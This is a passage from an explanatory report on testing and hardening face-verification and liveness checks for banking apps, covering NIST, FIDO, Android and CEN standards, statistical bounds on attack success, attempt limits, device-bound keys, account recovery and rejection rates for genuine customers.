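| FIDO face verification, Level 2 | 2,100 attempts, 15 people | 7% for each kind, 4% overall | 1 in 3,000 | 5% or 7% |
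| Android Class 3 | At least 100 attempts, 10 people | 7% overall, 40% for any one kind | 1 in 50,000 | 10% |

The NIST figures come from the two volumes of its guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) describes the largest fixed test. The laboratory chooses 14 kinds of false face, makes one of every kind for each of 15 people, and presents each one ten times. It must tailor four of the harder kinds to the product, but the test covers only attacks that need minimal expertise.

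Google sorts the biometric checks on Android phones into three classes, of which Class 3 is the strongest. According to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, testers first look for the angle and lighting at which a photo, video or 3D-printed mask works best, then measure how often it works under those conditions. Google allows a Class 3 phone to accept up to 40% of attempts with one kind of false face, but strongly recommends no more than 7%. The recommended test is imprecise, so a phone that scores 7% may have a true acceptance rate anywhere from 2% to 12%.

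Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted a limit closer to 1%. In the payoff example, a false face that works 7% of the time earns $105 per attempt on average and costs $20. A product can therefore meet any of these standards and still be profitable to attack.

Requirements for resisting injection attacks are less settled. For a FIDO certificate, the supplier must describe its protections, and the laboratory reads the description without attacking the product. For onboarding, Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for substitute cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones, and to test their image analysis on available forgeries. They set no pass mark for that analysis, but a company that relies on the service can ask how often the analysis misses forgeries.

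The European specification CEN/TS 18099 requires a laboratory to attack the product. CEN (2025) treats the false data and the method of getting it into the software separately, and grades evaluations by difficulty. According to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the laboratory also tests the product with genuine users, but it doesn't test presentation attacks or protected cryptographic hardware. A product could pass and still accept a mask, so a bank needs results from both injection and presentation attack tests.

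An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*. The standard's first working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, has chapters on metrics and on rating the difficulty of attacks.

| Attacker | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phone thief | Android's classes | Enrolling a new face with the passcode |
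| Relative | None | Family resemblance and gradual changes to a template |
| Fraud group | CEN/TS 18099, plus a presentation attack test | Methods invented after the test |
| Malware operator | CEN/TS 18099 | Stolen text codes |
| Insider or supplier | None | Poisoned models and replaced templates |
| Colluding owner | None | A genuine face used for somebody else's benefit |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. FIDO advises laboratories not to recruit identical twins, and its programme for components built into phones turns off template updates during testing. Android's protocol leaves out patterns and lights that don't copy the owner's face, which excludes most of the adversarial examples described earlier. According to the protocol, such attacks might one day work against depth sensors, and it would then be revised.

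A coerced owner would also pass all of these tests. Temoshok and colleagues instead require services to train staff who supervise onboarding to spot distress or coercion, and to have controls against staff colluding with applicants. Neither measure protects a phone's owner when a robber holds the phone up to their face.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a laboratory makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

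$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In the payoff example, an attack that takes $1,500 per success breaks even, before fixed costs, at a success rate of 1.33%. Ruling out a profitable attack therefore takes about 225 test attempts with no successes, since 3/225 is 1.33%. If the company caps the takings at $500, the break-even rate rises to 4% and 75 such attempts are enough. A payment limit therefore reduces both losses and the number of attempts needed to verify the liveness test.

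Smaller tests are more likely to miss serious weaknesses. A product that accepts 2% of false faces has a 22% chance of passing 75 attempts without accepting any, but only a 1% chance of passing 225. If one attempt succeeds, the laboratory needs about 356 attempts in total to show that the acceptance rate is below 1.33%.

FIDO uses the same reasoning for false matches, but with 80% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.61. At Level 1, 25 people form 300 pairs. If none match, the upper bound on the false-match rate is 1.61/300, or about 0.54%, which meets the 1% limit. Suppliers must also provide their own evidence for a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a test this small cannot establish it.

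FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives results for two Level 1 products. iProov's accepted 0.00% of false faces and rejected 0.14% of genuine attempts. Candour's accepted 1.76% and rejected 4.40%. If the laboratories tested each product with 2,100 false-face attempts, Candour's would have accepted 37 of them. A product that accepted none would have an upper bound of 0.14% on its true acceptance rate for false faces, assuming the attempts were independent.

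### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

Ten presentations of the same mask to the same phone are not ten independent tests. If the phone rejects the mask once, it will probably reject it again. A rough correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical results. For one kind of false face, FIDO's test makes 150 attempts on 15 people, ten for each. If ρ is 0.5 (an invented value), those are worth about 27 independent attempts, so a clean result bounds the success rate at 11% instead of 2%. If every repeat gave the same result, the test would be worth only 15 attempts.

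A bank would therefore learn more by testing more people, fake faces and phone models than by repeating the same tests. To get 225 roughly independent attempts, it could test 225 people once each. Even then, the result applies only to the phones and software version tested, and a supplier may update its liveness model within weeks.

An adaptive attacker would try several methods and keep the best, so each method needs its own bound. Suppose a laboratory divides 225 clean attempts equally among ten methods. The upper bound of 1.33% from all 225 attempts applies only to an attacker who chooses a method at random. Each method gets about 22 attempts, so its own upper bound is about 13%. Bounding every method at 1.33% would take about 2,250 clean attempts, and a method missing from the test would still have no bound.

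Laboratories can imitate some of this adaptation. Android's testers look for the weakest angle before they begin the counted attempts, and FIDO's laboratories tailor some of their false faces. A bank can go further and hire specialists to attack its complete app for a fixed number of weeks, changing their methods as they learn. Temoshok and colleagues recommend such exercises for a service's fraud defences. If the specialists fail to break in, the bank learns that a team with that much time and skill found no way through, but not how often other attackers would succeed.

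### Keys bound to the phone

If login requires a private key stored on the customer's phone, a remote fraud group has to obtain that phone or register a new one. This reduces the number of accounts the group can try, even if the liveness test doesn't improve.

NIST's guidelines for access to US government services have had a similar rule since 2017, and the July 2025 revision kept it. In it, Temoshok and colleagues allow a face check at login only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone holding a key, because ordinary false match rates do not account for active impersonation, faces are not secret, and methods for revoking a stolen template are not widely available. They also recommend matching on the device, because an attack on a central server can affect more people. If a server does the matching, it must authenticate the camera or the device before the face is captured.

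The rule is less strict at onboarding, when the customer has no registered key. A service may use an automated face match to link an applicant to a document, but it must also validate the document and the applicant's details. Private banks don't have to follow the guidelines unless another rule or contract requires it. Certification still lags behind the new version of the guidelines, although the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against them, had published updated criteria by July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

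India's central bank likewise requires two distinct factors for a digital payment, so a face can replace a PIN but can't be the only factor. Android's weaker safeguard requires a PIN, pattern or password at least every 72 hours on a Class 3 phone and every 24 hours on the others.

A bank that relies on keys also avoids depending on some of the weakest face checks, because Android lets an app use a face check to release a key only if the check is in Class 3, the strongest class. Class 2 checks can only give the app a yes or no, and apps can't use Class 1 checks at all. Customers whose phones have weaker face checks need another way to unlock the key, such as a PIN.

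Some systems copy keys to a customer's other devices through an online account, which makes it easier to replace a lost phone. But someone who breaks into that account may get the keys too. A bank can refuse such keys, or ask for another proof of identity when one appears on a new device.

A key also does not stop a thief who already has the phone and passcode. NIST requires a separate face check to authenticate after the phone is unlocked, but it allows the same face or PIN for both checks. A thief who has enrolled a new face on the phone can pass both.

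### How many attempts to allow

FIDO limits certified face verification to five transactions, each of which may include several captures. At login, Temoshok and colleagues allow ten consecutive failures if liveness detection meets their requirements. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt, and the system must turn off the face check after 100 failures. Agencies may set lower limits.

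The table shows the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | False face works 2% of the time | False face works 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 52% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% |

The 30-second waits add only 45 minutes to 100 attempts, so a thief with a stolen phone could make them all before the owner notices. The chances in the table are calculated for independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, so the real chances are lower. The limit of 100 still seems too high for a payment app, especially since a customer whose face is rejected five times can enter a PIN.

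Counting only consecutive failures also makes it easier for a relative to break in. Temoshok and colleagues recommend ignoring earlier failures once the user succeeds. If the limit is five and the owner logs in every day, a relative can try four times a day without reaching it, because each login resets the count. A bank could instead count all failures over a month and ask for a PIN when the total is unusually high.

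Strict limits on failed attempts let a stranger lock out a customer on purpose. To reduce that risk, Temoshok and colleagues suggest longer waits between attempts, tests for automated software, and checks on the user's location and behaviour. A key bound to the phone also helps, because the server can ignore attempts from unregistered phones.

### Delays and caps after a change of phone

After a change of phone, the bank can limit transfers for a few days and warn the customer through older contact details. If *L* is the limit during that period and *q* the share of victims who react before it ends, the attacker's average takings fall from *V* to

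$$V' = L + (1-q)(V-L)$$

Suppose V is $1,500, the limit is $200 and 80% of victims react in time. The average amount stolen per successful attempt falls to $460, and the break-even success rate rises from 1.33% to about 4.3%. A false face that works 2% of the time then loses the attacker about $11 per attempt. The attack stays unprofitable as long as at least 39% of victims react in time.

The warning has to reach the real customer. Temoshok and colleagues require services to notify people at a validated address after onboarding and explain how to dispute it. A bank can do the same after recovery, but a text to the new phone would reach the attacker. Some customers will miss every warning, and a patient attacker can wait until the cap ends.

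The cap also affects legitimate customers who change phones. If 300,000 customers a year register a new phone and the fraud group takes over 240 accounts, the bank restricts about 1,250 customers for every theft it might reduce. Most may hardly notice a $200 limit for three days, but a customer whose rent is due will notice it. The bank could exempt payments to people the customer has paid before, or lift the cap for customers who visit a branch or approve the change from their old phone.

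Payment figures support caps after a phone change only indirectly. The average loss per case of UK card fraud is now lower than in 2015, but the figures don't compare similar customers with and without such a cap, so we can't use them to estimate how many account takeovers a cap would prevent.

### A second proof for recovery

In the recovery example, the company could reduce monthly takeovers from 20 to one by requiring a second proof that attackers can provide in no more than 5% of cases, independently of whether they pass the face check. If attackers could intercept 10% of text codes, as in the earlier example, they would still take over two accounts a month.

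The second proof also makes the claim easier to test. If the company relied on the face check alone, it would need about 3,000 test attacks, all unsuccessful, to show that takeovers stay below 0.1% of attempts. With a second proof that stops 95% of attackers, the face check can let 2% of attacks through and still meet that limit, so 150 unsuccessful test attacks would be enough. The company then needs separate evidence for the 95%.

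A malware operator may have both the victim's face and their text messages, so a useful second proof should come from somewhere else. Under NIST's onboarding rules, a code sent by text is valid for at most ten minutes, one sent by email for 24 hours, and one posted within the contiguous United States for 21 days. Malware on a phone can't read a posted code, but a relative may open the letter, and the customer has to wait for it. NIST's login rules still allow codes sent over the telephone network, but classify them as "restricted" because of their weaknesses and require services to offer an alternative.

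Reducing the number of customers who need recovery is better still. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage people to register at least two means of authentication when they join. A customer with a second phone or a hardware key can replace a lost phone without a server face check. Many customers won't do this because it costs money and takes some planning, so the company still needs a safe recovery process.

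### Patterns across accounts

A fraud group can stay within the limits on each account by spreading its attempts across many accounts. Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking whether a phone number recently moved to a new device, how old an account is, and whether one device or network connection is making too many attempts. They add that the value of these checks depends on the data, the technology and the applicants.

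A limit on applications per device could have blocked most of the attempts in the loan fraud that Group-IB reported. The fraudsters made between 6,447 and 8,065 attempts from 88 devices. If the institution had recognised each device and allowed it five applications, at most 440 attempts would have passed the limit. But fraudsters can buy more phones or make one phone look like several. Attempts rose even after Group-IB's new measures cut the number of new devices.

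A bank can also search its existing customers for a new applicant's face. This might have exposed the Dutch fraudster, who used his own face in some of his selfies. Temoshok and colleagues permit such searches after a privacy assessment, provided no more than 1 in 1,000 wrongly matches the applicant to someone else. At that rate, a bank with a million applicants a year would have up to 1,000 false alarms. Staff must review a match before the service turns anyone away, partly because twins may both apply honestly.

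### What honest customers pay

A system that just meets NIST's limit of 1% wrong rejections at onboarding would turn away 10,000 of every million genuine applicants. At NIST's recommended limit for login, up to 50,000 of every million attempts by genuine users could fail. Good products wrongly reject far fewer people when the pictures are clear, but liveness detection and document checks add further rejections.

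Retrying helps only if the errors are random. If everyone had a 5% chance of rejection on each attempt, about 1 person in 8,000 would fail three times in a row. Someone whom the camera rejects half the time, perhaps because of a disability or poor lighting at home, would fail three times in a row one time in eight. A low average rejection rate can therefore hide a few customers who rarely get in.

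For onboarding, Temoshok and colleagues require each demographic group's error rates to be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If the system rejects 1% of genuine applicants overall, it may reject at most 1.25% in any group defined by sex, age or skin tone. FIDO's comparison between groups is optional and covers only wrong rejections, so it would not reveal a group that is easier to impersonate. FIDO's tests also exclude people under 18.

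NIST requires one threshold for all users, so if one group has a high false match rate, a bank may have to raise the threshold for everyone until the worst-affected group meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. This can inconvenience all users, though a better network may make the increase unnecessary. Lowering the threshold for people the system often rejects would make their accounts easier to attack, so those people need another way to log in.

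At login, NIST requires services to offer an option that doesn't use biometrics. At onboarding, it recommends trained staff, called trusted referees, who can help people with disabilities, older people and those without the usual documents. It also lets someone who has proved their own identity vouch for an applicant. A fraud group will try these routes too, so referees need enough time to examine each case. If the service sends referees applicants who failed a fraud check, it must give the referees a summary of the failures.
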